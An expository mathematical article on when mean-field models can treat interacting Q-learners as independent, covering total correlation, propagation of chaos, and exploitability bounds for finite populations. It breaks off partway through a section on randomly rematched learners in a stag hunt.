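# Independence assumptions in mean-field models of interacting learners

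## What it means to treat learners as independent

A mean-field model of interacting learners describes a group of agents, each adapting to rewards that depend on what the others do. It simplifies their interactions by having each agent respond to the group's average behaviour instead of to every other agent individually. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, list uses in robot swarms, traffic, electricity grids, epidemics, opinion dynamics and financial markets. The simplification assumes that once the modeller knows the averages, observing one agent gives no further information about another. Learning can undermine this assumption because agents' past actions affect one another's rewards, and therefore what each of them learns. Whether this affects the model's predictions depends on the game and on which quantity the modeller wants to predict.

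### Learners and repeated games

A game consists of some agents, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. In a repeated game the agents play the same game round after round. A learner is an agent that changes how it chooses actions in response to the rewards or messages it receives. Its state is whatever it carries from one round to the next, such as value estimates or a memory, and its policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks each action. (In reinforcement learning "state" more often means the condition of the environment, such as the positions of cars on a road. A learner's state is internal to the learner.)

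Q-learning is the standard example. The learner keeps one number, q(a), for each action a. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it makes the update

q(a) ← q(a) + α (r − q(a)),

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and it leaves the estimates for all other actions alone. This is the version that Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, use for agents on a network. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the new estimate is 0.55. The same update reads (1 − α) q(a) + α r, which makes q(a) a discounted history of the rewards from that action, as *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) puts it: an old reward loses a fraction α of its weight each time the learner plays a again. To turn estimates into a policy, the learner commonly picks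 action a with probability proportional to exp(β q(a)). A small β gives nearly random play, and a large β gives nearly always the action with the highest estimate.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, chosen independently, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In one simple game, two learners each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. This game has three Nash equilibria. Both learners can always play A, both can always play B, or each can toss its own fair coin. With the coins, each learner earns 1/2 on average, and neither can do better by changing only its own policy, because the other's coin makes A and B equally good.

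### The mean field

A complete prediction for a group of learners is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of their states or actions. The marginal of one learner is the distribution of its own state or action, ignoring the others. Multiplying the marginals gives a product distribution, in which the learners are independent by construction.

Assuming independence greatly reduces how many numbers are needed to describe the agents' joint distribution. If each of N agents has k possible states, there are k^N combinations, and a general joint distribution takes k^N − 1 numbers because the probabilities sum to one. A product of individual distributions takes only N(k − 1). For 20 agents with two states each, that is 20 numbers instead of 1,048,575. A mean-field model usually also treats the agents as interchangeable, so a single distribution of states or actions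 across the population, the mean field, represents all of them and takes k − 1 numbers however large N is. Interchangeability is a separate assumption from independence, and either can hold without the other.

The idea comes from the physics of magnets. In 1907 Pierre Weiss tried to explain why metals such as iron can stay magnetised below a certain temperature but lose their magnetisation above it. He replaced the fluctuating fields that act on each atom from the other atoms with a single "molecular field". Kadanoff (2009) explains in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* that this meant replacing the fluctuating neighbours with their statistical averages. This reduces the problem of many atoms to that of one atom in a steady field, with the consistency condition that the atom's average behaviour must reproduce that field.

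Weiss's curve fitted his measurements on magnetite well. But where only a few neighbours act on each atom, Kadanoff calls the theory only qualitatively accurate, because the field varies too fast for its average to represent its effect. For atoms in a line, the theory wrongly predicts that they align, when random breaks in the chain destroy the alignment at any temperature above absolute zero. Averaging works much better in the electrodynamics of bulk matter, where a great many charges act over long distances.

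Economists and sociologists took the same step with people. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) describes a model in which a person's benefit from a choice rises with each other person who makes the same choice. Because those others are choosing too, everybody's choices are correlated, and the general problem is hard to solve. The mean-field version replaces the sum over individuals with a constant times the average opinion. This crude approximation still produces tipping points, where a small change in costs shifts the whole population. With learners, the consistency condition depends on the learning itself, because the mean field sets the payoffs, the payoffs change the value estimates, and the estimates determine the next mean field.

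### A pair that always matches

Suppose that two learners in the matching game both play A half the time and both play B the other half. They always match, so their payoff is 1. Each marginal is 50/50, so the product of the marginals gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Under that distribution, the learners would match only half the time and their expected payoff would be 1/2.

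Two Q-learners can reach this pattern without being designed to. Suppose both start with estimates of zero, and each takes the action with the higher estimate or tosses a fair coin when its two estimates tie. If they choose different actions, both receive 0 and no estimate changes. The first time they match, say on A, both raise their estimate of A to α and play A from then on. Among many such pairs, half end on A and half on B. For a modeller who does not know which pair they are observing, the pair's actions follow the joint distribution above.

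The product distribution instead describes the coin-tossing equilibrium, which has the same marginals but half the payoff. A third pair, which always mismatches, could also have these marginals, with a payoff of zero.

### Independent choices, independent states, shared causes

The word "independent" covers three assumptions, and the matching pair satisfies some of them.

**Independent choices** means that each learner draws its action separately from its own policy, so the actions are independent given the learners' states. The Q-learners satisfy this. Carmona and Laurière build it into their basic definition of a multi-agent problem, where the probability of a combination of actions, given the state of the system, is the product of the individual policies. For software agents with separate random number generators, assuming this introduces no error because the program works that way.

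Treating learners as independent becomes a real approximation when the modeller conditions on less than the agents do. In imitation learning, for example, a program fits policies to recorded behaviour. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas*, use "mean-field assumption" to mean that agents act independently given the situation they all observe. Footballers who have agreed on a plan violate this assumption because the recorded positions don't include the plan. *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (2020) criticises the same factorisation as a "vulnerable simplification" and makes each agent's policy depend on the actions it expects from the others. Wang, Yu and colleagues object that agents still cannot coordinate if they then sample their actions separately. They instead keep the marginals and multiply them by a copula, a function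 that represents only the dependence between the agents.

**Independent states** is a much stronger assumption, under which the joint distribution of the learners' states is a product. The matching pair violates it after one round. At the start both states are certain, so they are trivially independent. After one round, both learners favour A with probability 1/4, both favour B with probability 1/4, and neither has changed with probability 1/2. Each learner's state now determines the other's, although they drew their actions separately, because the reward depends on both actions and enters both estimates.

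*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives the learning equations for two Q-learners in a game with two actions, which show where this assumption enters. The first learner's expected payoff from each action is its payoff matrix times y, the second learner's policy, and its estimates move towards those payoffs. This calculation needs only independent choices if y is the opponent's current policy, but it also needs independent states if y is an average over all the states the opponent might be in. In a settled matching pair, the opponent's actual policy is all A or all B, and the action the learner has settled on earns 1. With the averaged policy, which is 50/50, either action appears to earn 1/2.

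Wang, Hua and Liu state the independence assumption explicitly for Q-learners on a network. Given the population's average policy, the actions of an agent's neighbours are mutually independent, and each neighbour plays every action with the population-average probability, as if the agent drew new neighbours from the whole population every round. For an agent with a single neighbour, mutual independence holds trivially, so the only remaining assumption is that the neighbour behaves like the population average whatever the agent's own state. The matching pair violates this assumption. Wang, Hua and Liu state that the approximation suppresses local correlations, and they test it against agent-based simulations, which follow every agent individually. The usual theoretical defence of independent states is propagation of chaos, the result that agents who start independent and interact weakly stay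 nearly independent as their number grows.

**Conditional independence** is independence given a shared cause. Suppose the two learners had no history and an announcer tossed a coin in front of them, with both playing A on heads and B on tails. Their actions would be perfectly correlated, with the same joint distribution as before, but independent once we condition on the toss. Carmona and Laurière allow for such causes as common noise, meaning shocks that affect every agent at once. Their mean field is then the distribution of an agent's state and action given those shocks, so it remains random even in an infinite population.

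A modeller cannot distinguish a shared coin from a shared history using data on the actions alone, since both give the same frequencies. To correct the model, however, the modeller has to add the coin in the first case and keep track of who played whom in the second.

### What the learners know about each other

A modeller makes these independence assumptions about the collective. They are separate from what a learner can observe of the others, though the term "independent learner" makes the two easy to confuse. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, an independent learner is an agent that runs a single-agent algorithm and treats everyone else as part of its environment. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, interpret this obliviousness as a subjective belief about the system, which may be false but which the agent can still act on rationally.

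Such a learner need not be statistically independent of the others. The two Q-learners in the matching game store nothing about each other, yet their states are perfectly correlated. Conversely, two agents that constantly watch each other can have independent states if their rewards and choices depend only on their own past actions. Yongacoglu and colleagues vary how much of the population a learner observes, from all of it down to the learner's own local state. This changes what the learner can respond to, but it does not determine whether a product distribution describes the population well.

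### How far the truth is from a product

The standard measure of the distance is total correlation, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the joint distribution to the product of its marginals. The divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the sum of P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)] over all outcomes x with P(x) > 0. *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) gives an equivalent definition for any number of variables: the sum of the entropies of the marginals minus the entropy of the joint distribution. Total correlation is zero only under independence, and for two agents it equals their mutual information.

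For the matching pair, each marginal is a fair coin with one bit of entropy. The joint distribution also has one bit of entropy, since only two equally likely combinations occur. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If N agents all follow the same coin, the total correlation is N − 1 bits.

No product distribution is closer to the joint distribution than the product of its true marginals. This follows from an identity in *Exponential Sampling Lower Bounds for Polynomial Sources* (2026): the divergence from a joint distribution to any product equals the total correlation plus the divergences between the individual marginals. In the matching pair, giving both learners a 60/40 policy raises the divergence from 1 bit to 1.06 bits.

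This ranking depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. With the product as P and the truth as Q, the 50/50 product has infinite divergence because it gives probability to mismatches that never happen. The closest products are "both always A" and "both always B", each with a divergence of one bit. Variational derivations of the mean-field theory of magnets minimise the divergence in this order, and below the critical temperature their solutions are likewise magnetised in one of the two directions.

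### What the error does to payoffs

Total correlation does not depend on the payoffs, so it cannot by itself give the error in a payoff forecast. For two agents with two actions the exact error is easy to derive. Let p and s be the probabilities that learner 1 and learner 2 play A, and let c be the covariance between the two events, c = P(A,A) − ps. The marginals are the same in the truth and in the product, so if the truth has c more probability on (A,A), it must have c less on (A,B), c less on (B,A) and c more on (B,B). Writing u(A,B) for the payoff to learner 1 when it plays A and the other plays B, and likewise for the rest,

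true payoff − product payoff = c × [u(A,A) − u(A,B) − u(B,A) + u(B,B)].

For the matching pair, c is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 and the bracket is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, so the product understates the payoff by 1/2. For the pair that always mismatches, c is −1/4, so the product overstates the payoff by 1/2.

The bracket measures how far the effect of one agent's action depends on what the other does. It is zero when payoffs are additive, meaning that u(a,b) is a function of a plus a function of b. The product then gives the right average payoff however strongly the agents are correlated. If an agent's payoff is an average over several neighbours, as in the model of Wang, Hua and Liu, the formula applies to each neighbour separately, so the expected payoff is affected by correlations between the agent and each neighbour but not by correlations among the neighbours. Three agents in such a game can have one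 bit of total correlation with no payoff error. For example, if two of them choose their actions by tossing fair coins and the third plays A exactly when those two match, every pair is independent.

When payoffs are additive, treating the agents' actions as independent gives the correct average payoff but can give the wrong reward for each action, which is what a learner responds to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. In an additive version, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Suppose that a pair cooperates together half the time and defects together half the time. The average payoff is 1, with or without the independence assumption. But the learners receive 2 when they cooperate and 0 when they defect, whereas under independence they would receive 0.5 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking of the two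 actions. The error in the reward from action A is (c/p) × [u(A,A) − u(A,B)], where p is the probability that an agent chooses A and c is the covariance between the two agents' choices of A. This error is zero only if the agents are uncorrelated or the other agent's action makes no difference to the reward from A.

The exact formula grows unwieldy with more actions or agents, but Pinsker's inequality gives a general bound on the error. If the highest and lowest payoffs differ by R, the error is at most R × √(T/2), where T is the total correlation in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) gives the inequality for the expectation of any bounded function, such as a payoff. *Predicting the ancestral character changes in a tree* (2013), on evolutionary trees, applies it to the case needed here, comparing a joint distribution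 with the product of its marginals. The event it considers is that a guess based on one variable matches the other. For the matching pair, the bound is √(0.693/2) = 0.59, and the true error is 0.5.

The bound is tighter for weaker correlations. The table keeps both marginals at 50/50 and varies how often the pair matches.

| Share of rounds in which the pair matches | Covariance | True payoff error | Total correlation (bits) | Pinsker bound |
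|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.59 |

Because of the square root, a total correlation that looks negligible can accompany a sizeable error. Three hundredths of a bit is enough for an error of a tenth of the payoff range. For whole populations, the bound can be too loose to rule anything out. If four agents follow the same coin, their total correlation is three bits and the bound exceeds the entire payoff range. When payoffs come from pairwise encounters, it is better to apply the bound to one pair at a time, which in this example lowers it to 0.59 of the payoff range.

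## Why large populations can become nearly independent, and how many agents that takes

When two agents play each other, treating them as independent gives a payoff error proportional to the covariance between their actions. In a large population where every agent interacts with every other, each agent makes up only a small part of what the others respond to, so the covariance between any two of them can be tiny. Its size depends on the number of agents, how strongly they respond to the average, and how long they have been interacting.

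### Chaos in Kac's sense

Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century theory of gases assumes that molecules behave independently when there are very many of them. *Well-posedness and propagation of chaos for multi-agent models with strategies* (Baldi and Morandotti, 2025) traces mean-field models of agents back to this assumption. The assumption needs justification because every collision makes the velocities of two molecules depend on each other.

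In 1956, Mark Kac defined what it means for particles in a large system to be nearly independent. Take a sequence of systems with a growing number of particles N, and pick a fixed number k of them. The sequence is chaotic if the joint distribution of those k particles approaches a product of k identical distributions as N grows. ("Chaos" here means independence and is unrelated to the butterfly effect.) Kac then proved, for a simplified model of colliding particles, that a system that starts chaotic is still chaotic at any later time, so chaos propagates. *Random many-particle systems* (2011) outlines the proof, which covers any bounded stretch of time but not an infinite one, a restriction that matters a great deal for learners.

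Kac's definition of chaos concerns a few agents among many, and does not require the joint distribution of the whole population to be close to a product. *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field diffusions* (Lacker, 2021) recalls that the definition is still equivalent to a condition on the whole population. A few agents become independent in the limit exactly when the actual distribution of states across the population converges to a fixed, non-random distribution. So a modeller who relies on a non-random mean field is also relying on chaos, and vice versa.

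### Why the average settles down

The variance of an average shows why the two go together. Agents are exchangeable if relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Each agent then has the same variance σ², and each pair has the same covariance c. The average over N agents contains N variance terms and N(N − 1) covariance terms, all divided by N², so

variance of the average = σ²/N + (1 − 1/N) c.

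The first term always shrinks as 1/N, but the second shrinks only if c does. Suppose each agent plays A or B with equal probability, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. Then σ² = 1, and the average is the share playing A minus the share playing B. If 10,000 agents are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01. If every pair has a covariance of just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.1, even with a million agents. If the covariance is 1/N, the variance is about 2/N, so it falls at the same rate as it would under independence.

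Exchangeability is weaker than it may seem. Suppose N learners have played the matching game in fixed pairs, each pair has settled on A or B independently by chance, and the learners' labels are then shuffled. Two learners picked at random are partners with probability 1/(N − 1), so their covariance is 1/(N − 1). The population is therefore chaotic in Kac's sense, and its average converges as N grows. But each learner always matches its partner and earns 1, while the product distribution gives a payoff of 1/2. Kac's definition concerns agents picked at random, so it yields correct payoffs only if those are also the agents who play each other, as in a population where everybody interacts with everybody.

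### Pairing every agent with an independent copy

The best-known proof of propagation of chaos compares each real agent with an imaginary one. Lacker credits the method to Alain-Sol Sznitman's lectures, *Topics in propagation of chaos* (1991). A discrete-time version uses only elementary steps.

Suppose each agent i has a numerical state X_i, and all the agents' initial states are drawn independently from the same distribution. In each round, an agent's next state depends on its current state, the population average of some function g of the agents' states, and its own random draw. Because the average is taken over N agents, a change in one agent's state changes the average by an amount of order 1/N.

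We give each agent i a copy with state Y_i. The copy starts from the same state as the agent and receives the same random draws, but it responds to m, the average in an infinite population, instead of the actual population average. This m may change from round to round, but it is not random, so no copy can influence another. Since their starting states and random draws are also independent, the copies are exactly independent at all times. We still have to show that the real agents stay close to their copies.

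Let D(t) be the expected distance between an agent and its copy after t rounds. By exchangeability it is the same for every agent, and D(0) = 0. Suppose that an agent's next state moves by at most a times any change in its current state, plus b times any change in the average, and that g changes by no more than the state does. Two things then drive an agent and its copy apart. They already differ a little, and they respond to different averages. The average over the real agents differs from the average over the copies by at most D(t) in expectation. The average over the copies differs from m by at most about s/√N, where s bounds the standard deviation of g for one copy, because the copies are independent. Together,

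D(t+1) ≤ (a + b) D(t) + b s/√N.

Writing L for a + b and applying this inequality round after round gives

D(t) ≤ (b s/√N) × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

For any fixed number of rounds, the right-hand side goes to zero at a rate of 1/√N, so any few real agents end up close to the same number of independent copies. This convergence is called propagation of chaos.

Whether the rate is useful depends on the size of L. With a million agents, bs = 0.1 and 50 rounds, the bound is 0.001 for L = 0.9, 0.005 for L = 1 and 0.12 for L = 1.1. After 100 rounds, it is still 0.001 for L = 0.9, but it has risen to 0.01 for L = 1 and about 14 for L = 1.1. In most models, a bound of 14 is too large to be informative.

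### What goes wrong without each condition

Near independence requires each agent to have only a small influence on any other. If an agent responds to a single partner, the average over N copies becomes a single draw, which fluctuates by s instead of s/√N, so the gap no longer shrinks as the population grows. The same happens if everybody watches one leader. On a sparse network, the size of the fluctuation depends on the number of neighbours an agent has rather than on N.

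**Independent starts.** Learners that all start from the same fixed estimates satisfy this condition, since constants are independent. If they all start from one randomly chosen set of estimates, they are dependent because they share that random start, and the dependence persists unless the dynamics erase the effect of the initial estimates. A little initial dependence does no harm, because Lacker's theorem allows as much dependence at the start as it does later.

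**Separate randomness.** A shock that hits every agent also hits every copy, so the copies are independent only once the shock is known.

**Smooth responses.** A learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate can switch actions after an arbitrarily small change in the average, so no finite b exists. If it instead chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(β q), b is finite but grows with β. A finite b is needed more for this method of proof than for near-independence itself. Lacker proves chaos for abrupt responses too, as long as they are bounded and each agent has enough noise of its own to smooth out the jump. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) notes that when states jump, as in collisions, coupling an agent with a copy is no longer natural, which motivates methods that compare the probability distributions directly.

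Baldi and Morandotti apply the coupling to agents that resemble learners. Each agent has a position and a mixed strategy, which is a policy in the sense used here. In their simplest example, the strategy is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the agent leads or follows. Both position and strategy respond to the distribution across the population. If the agents' initial states are independent and identically distributed and their responses are smooth, the agents become independent as their number grows. These agents differ from Q-learners in that random noise enters only the position and the strategy drifts smoothly, whereas a Q-learner updates its estimates from actions and rewards that it samples.

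### A sharper rate for a few agents among many

The coupling bounds the distance between agents and copies. For payoffs it is more convenient to bound the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because Pinsker's inequality then bounds the payoff error directly. Lacker does this for agents that move in continuous time, each driven by its own random noise and by an influence b(x_i, x_j) averaged over the other n − 1 agents. The divergence from the joint distribution of k agents to the limiting product is of order (k/n)², whereas earlier proofs had given only k/n. The total correlation among the k agents is at most this divergence, so the same bound applies to it.

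The older proofs bounded the divergence for the whole population by a constant and then divided it evenly among the agents, which gives a group of k agents a fraction k/n of it. But dependence is between pairs of agents, so a group's divergence depends on how many pairs it contains. If two agents have a correlation of order 1/n, their mutual information is of order 1/n², because mutual information grows with the square of a weak correlation. A population of n agents has about n²/2 pairs, so the total is of constant order, which agrees with the older bound. A group of k agents has about k²/2 pairs, so its total is of order k²/n².

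Lacker's rate reduces the error for a pair of agents from order 1/√n to order 1/n. For two agents out of 10,000, with the unknown constants set to one, the payoff error is up to 1% of the payoff range under the older rate and up to 0.014% under Lacker's. The variance formula also requires the 1/n rate. Lacker points out that a pair within 1/n of a product gives the population average a variance of order 1/n, whereas the weaker estimate would give only 1/√n.

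The proof tracks H_k, the divergence for k agents, and shows that it grows no faster than

M k(k − 1)²/(n − 1)² + γ k (H_{k+1} − H_k).

The first term comes from the influence of the k agents on one another. The second comes from the rest of the population, and its size depends on how strongly the state of one further agent depends on the states of the first k, which H_{k+1} − H_k measures. The bound for k agents therefore depends on the bound for k + 1, and so on up to the whole population, where a crude estimate is enough to start from. Working back down from that estimate gives a first bound of order k³/n², and using that bound to re-estimate the first term improves it to k²/n².

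Apart from nearly independent starts and a well-behaved limiting equation, Lacker needs two conditions. First, the influence must have a finite variance, which M bounds. Second, if the limiting distribution is replaced by another, the square of the change in the average influence on an agent must be at most γ times the divergence between the two distributions. Any bounded influence satisfies this second condition. Singular forces, which grow without limit as two particles approach each other, generally do not, and without the condition the difference H_{k+1} − H_k no longer controls the influence of the rest of the population. Han (2022), in *Entropic propagation of chaos for mean field diffusion with L^p interactions*, recovers the rate for some singular forces. For influences that grow in proportion to the state, Han obtains only k/n, and only up to a fixed time.

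The rate is the best possible, since Lacker gives an example with normally distributed states that attains it. But the constant in front of it grows exponentially with time. If the influence never exceeds 1 in size and the agents start independently, Lacker's formula guarantees a divergence below 0.01 nats for two agents over one unit of time once there are about 79,000 agents. Over five units of time, the same guarantee requires about 5 × 10^15 agents. Lacker does not claim that the constant is tight, so these figures show how the guarantee weakens over time and overstate how many agents a real system needs.

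In a single run, the population average typically misses its limit by about 1/√n. According to results that Lacker surveys, the expected value of a smooth function of the population distribution misses by only about 1/n, because overshoots and undershoots largely cancel when averaged over many runs. With a million agents, these errors are about one in a thousand and one in a million.

### How a small imbalance grows

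The exponential growth in these bounds can be real or an artefact of the proof, and the matching game shows both cases. Suppose N learners play it in a single population, where each meets a random opponent. In the first round, each learner tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. After every round, they observe the shares of A and B, calculate each action's average payoff, and choose their next action with probabilities proportional to exp(β × payoff).

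Let y be the share playing A minus the share playing B. The payoffs of the two actions differ by y, and the choice rule makes the next value of y equal to tanh(βy/2) on average. In an infinite population y starts at zero and stays there, but in a finite one it starts about 1/√N above or below zero. As long as y is small, each round multiplies it by L = β/2.

Given the last shares, the learners choose independently. What makes them dependent is that they all respond to the same random y. The covariance between two learners is the average of tanh²(βy/2), or about L² times the variance of y in the previous round. Putting this into the variance formula gives

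next variance of y ≈ 1/N + L² × current variance of y.

With β = 1, L is 1/2. The variance of the imbalance levels off at 4/(3N) and the covariance between two learners at 1/(3N), so the learners stay nearly independent however long they play. With β = 4, L is 2 and the imbalance doubles every round. A million learners start with an imbalance of about 0.001, which grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten rounds and reaches order one. The covariance between two learners is about 0.0014 after five rounds and 0.09 after eight. The imbalance y eventually settles near +0.96 or −0.96, with about 98% of the learners on one action.

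Each learner is still equally likely to be playing A or B, because chance decides which action wins. The mean-field model therefore gets the marginals exactly right, but it gives a payoff of 0.5 when the true payoff is about 0.96. Enlarging the population from a million to a trillion delays this outcome by only ten rounds. Starting the mean-field equation from the shares observed after the first few rounds does help, because by then the growing imbalance is much larger than the new randomness and the rest of its path is nearly deterministic.

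When L is below 1, the sum in the coupling bound never exceeds 1/(1 − L), and the guarantee holds for all time. Recent work establishes such guarantees for richer models. Tenaglia and Tanzi (2026), in *Uniform in time propagation of chaos for noisy mean-field coupled maps*, study agents that move around a circle in discrete steps, under the influence of the population and of noise. After n steps, the distance from the joint distribution to a product is at most

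κ^n × (initial distance) + C/√N,

where κ is below 1 and C does not depend on N or n. The first term goes further than Kac's theorem: the dynamics actively remove any dependence present at the start. If κ were 0.9, less than 1% of it would remain after 44 steps. Han notes that the (k/n)² rate can also be made uniform in time for the singular forces in that paper.

No bound that holds for all time can cover the matching population with β = 4. The balanced state and the two lopsided states all solve the same mean-field equation, but a finite population that starts near the balanced state always moves to one of the lopsided ones. Such a bound requires the effects of past states to fade, but when several conventions are possible, the one a population has adopted continues to affect its behavior.

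### Mean-field games and exploitability

In applications the agents usually optimise, and the modeller wants to know whether a policy computed for an infinite population is still good in a finite one. A mean-field game is one such model. Each agent has a state, such as its location. It chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and both the reward and the move may depend on the distribution of states across the population. An equilibrium is a policy that is optimal for a single agent who takes the population's distribution as given, and that produces the same distribution when all agents follow it.

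Exploitability measures how far a policy is from a Nash equilibrium. It is the most that one agent could gain by switching to another policy while the rest keep theirs. A mean-field equilibrium policy has zero exploitability in an infinite population. In a finite population of N agents, the same policy usually has positive exploitability, because the agents' actual distribution fluctuates around the one the policy was designed for.

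Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, bound it for games with finitely many states and actions, a horizon of H rounds and rewards between 0 and 1. The key quantity is again called L, and measures the population's sensitivity to itself: if two populations follow the same policy, L is the largest factor by which the difference between their distributions can grow in one round. The exploitability is then at most of order

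H² (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L) √N),

or H³/√N if L = 1.

The proof begins with an inequality of the same form as the one for the coupling. The expected difference between the actual and theoretical distributions is at most L times its value in the previous round, plus a sampling error of order 1/√N. Summing over rounds gives the factor (1 − L^H)/(1 − L). The factor H² arises because an agent collects rewards in H rounds, and in each round all the earlier errors have shifted its state. If the agents have learned only an approximate equilibrium, with exploitability δ in the infinite population, the bound increases by 2δ.

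The table gives the number of agents at which this bound falls to a tenth of the highest possible total reward. These numbers are calculated with the bound's constant factor set to one, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

| Sensitivity L | Agents needed for 10 rounds | Agents needed for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 16 million |
| 2 | 10 billion | 4 × 10^16 |

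For L up to 1 the requirement grows as a power of the horizon. Above 1 it grows exponentially.

The same 1/√N bound holds for models with memory. In *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with Volterra Dynamics*, Fontana, Martini and Pham (2026) study a model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which each agent's entire past affects how its state moves. If every agent applies the mean-field equilibrium policy to its own history, no agent can gain more than order 1/√N by deviating, even if it can observe the random shocks of all the others. To prove this, they enlarge each agent's state to include everything from the past that still matters, and show that these enlarged states become independent. Independence of the current states alone would not be enough, because the policy depends on the memory. A proof for learners whose policies depend on stored estimates would likewise need to include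 those estimates in the state.

### A game in which the mean-field policy fails

Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which the loss itself grows exponentially, so the exponential upper bound is not merely a loose one.

The agents stand on the left or on the right, and at the start each side is equally likely. The game proceeds in cycles of two rounds. In the first round of a cycle every agent makes a bet, A or B. In the second it collects its reward and then moves to a new side, whatever it has bet. Each agent goes left with a probability that depends on the share x of the agents who were on the left:

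probability of going left = 1/2 + 8 (x − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1.

Bet A is that the agent is in the majority, and bet B is that it is in the minority. The reward for A is the size of the agent's own side divided by the size of the larger side. The reward for B uses the size of the opposite side instead of the agent's own. Two small additional rewards make the equilibrium unique.

In the infinite population, exactly half of the agents are on each side in every cycle. Both bets have the same payoff, and the unique equilibrium policy is to choose each with probability 1/2.

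In a finite population the initial split is slightly uneven. Among a million agents, a typical share on the left is 50.05%. The rule multiplies the excess over one half by eight, so the share becomes about 50.4% after one cycle, 53.2% after two and 75.6% after three. After the fourth cycle every agent is on the left and stays there. Each cycle also adds new sampling errors, which can counteract this growth. Yardim and colleagues show that these errors are unlikely to reduce the growth factor from eight to below five, so with probability at least 9% the imbalance grows at least fivefold in each cycle until one side is empty.

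From then on, an agent that always bets on being in the majority earns the full reward in every cycle, while one that follows the mean-field policy earns it half the time. The loss is therefore half a reward per cycle, or about H/4 over the whole game. Since the collapse takes a number of rounds proportional to log N, the exploitability grows linearly with H unless N is at least of order 2^H. The explicit estimate in the proof is conservative. For a million agents, it shows a loss only from about 115 rounds on, although the calculation above puts the collapse at about eight rounds.

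This game satisfies every condition for propagation of chaos. The agents are exchangeable, start independently, have their own random draws, respond smoothly, and each influences the rest by order 1/N. For any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population becomes independent. The mean-field model also correctly gives each agent a probability of 1/2 of being on the left at the start of every cycle. But after the collapse all the agents are on the same side, so their total correlation is N − 1 bits, and the whole value of bet A comes from that correlation.

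The finite game is not hard to play well. Yardim and colleagues remark that some fixed policy has an exploitability per round of order (log N)/H, which goes to zero as the game gets longer, but a modeller who solves only the infinite game has no reason to look for that policy.

Much of the literature on finite-horizon games avoids such collapses by assuming that the population does not affect how an agent's state changes. Then L is at most 1, and the bound is H³/√N. If policies are also fixed, the agents' states are exactly independent, and only their rewards are linked. The assumption helps less when agents learn as they play, because a learner's estimates change with its rewards, which depend on the population. Once the estimates count as part of the state, the population affects how that state changes, and L can exceed 1 again.

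### Discounted games without an end

Many models have no final round. Instead they multiply a reward t rounds away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and look for a policy that is optimal against a distribution which the policy itself leaves unchanged. For these stationary games Yardim and colleagues prove an exploitability of at most order

(1 − γ)^(−3) / √N,

provided that the population dynamics are non-expansive. This means that two populations following the same policy never move further apart, so L is at most 1. Sampling errors then add up from round to round without multiplying, and discounting keeps their sum finite. With the constant again set to one, keeping the bound to a tenth of the highest possible total reward takes a million agents for γ = 0.9 and ten billion for γ = 0.99.

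Without this condition the worst case is of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)), for γ above about 0.71. The exponent comes from how long a small imbalance takes to grow. In a variant of the left-right game, an imbalance of 1/√N at least doubles in each cycle of two rounds with a probability that does not shrink as N grows, so it reaches order one after about log₂ N rounds. The mean-field policy does not start to lose a substantial amount until then, and a loss that far in the future has a weight of γ^(log₂ N), which equals N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

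A larger population therefore helps only by pushing the loss further into the discounted future. In a non-expansive game, quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound. In the worst case, halving the loss takes about 96 times as many agents for γ = 0.9, and about 6 × 10^20 times as many for γ = 0.99. Yardim and colleagues adjust one small reward in this game to the size of the population, so the result describes the worst game for each N and doesn't show that any single game stays equally bad as N grows.

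## Populations of Q-learners who meet a few random opponents

The bounds for large populations rely on each agent responding to an average over many others. In many simulations, however, each learner meets only one or two randomly drawn opponents per round and updates its estimates from those encounters alone. A larger population makes any two learners less likely to have met before, but it does not make their rewards less noisy. The learners can therefore be nearly independent while each still undergoes large random fluctuations. A mean-field model that correctly treats learners as independent can still fail if it omits these fluctuations.

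### Why rematching keeps learners independent

In *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning*, Leung, Hu and Leung (2022) study a population of N Q-learners. In each round, every learner chooses an action, plays it against m random opponents and updates its estimate for that action with the average payoff. The case m = 1 is called social learning, and researchers often use it to study how norms and cooperation emerge.

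One of the games is a stag hunt. A player who hunts stag gets 3 if the opponent also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare gets 2 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter. If half the population hunts stag, both actions have an average payoff of 1.5, so hunting stag with probability 1/2 is a Nash equilibrium.

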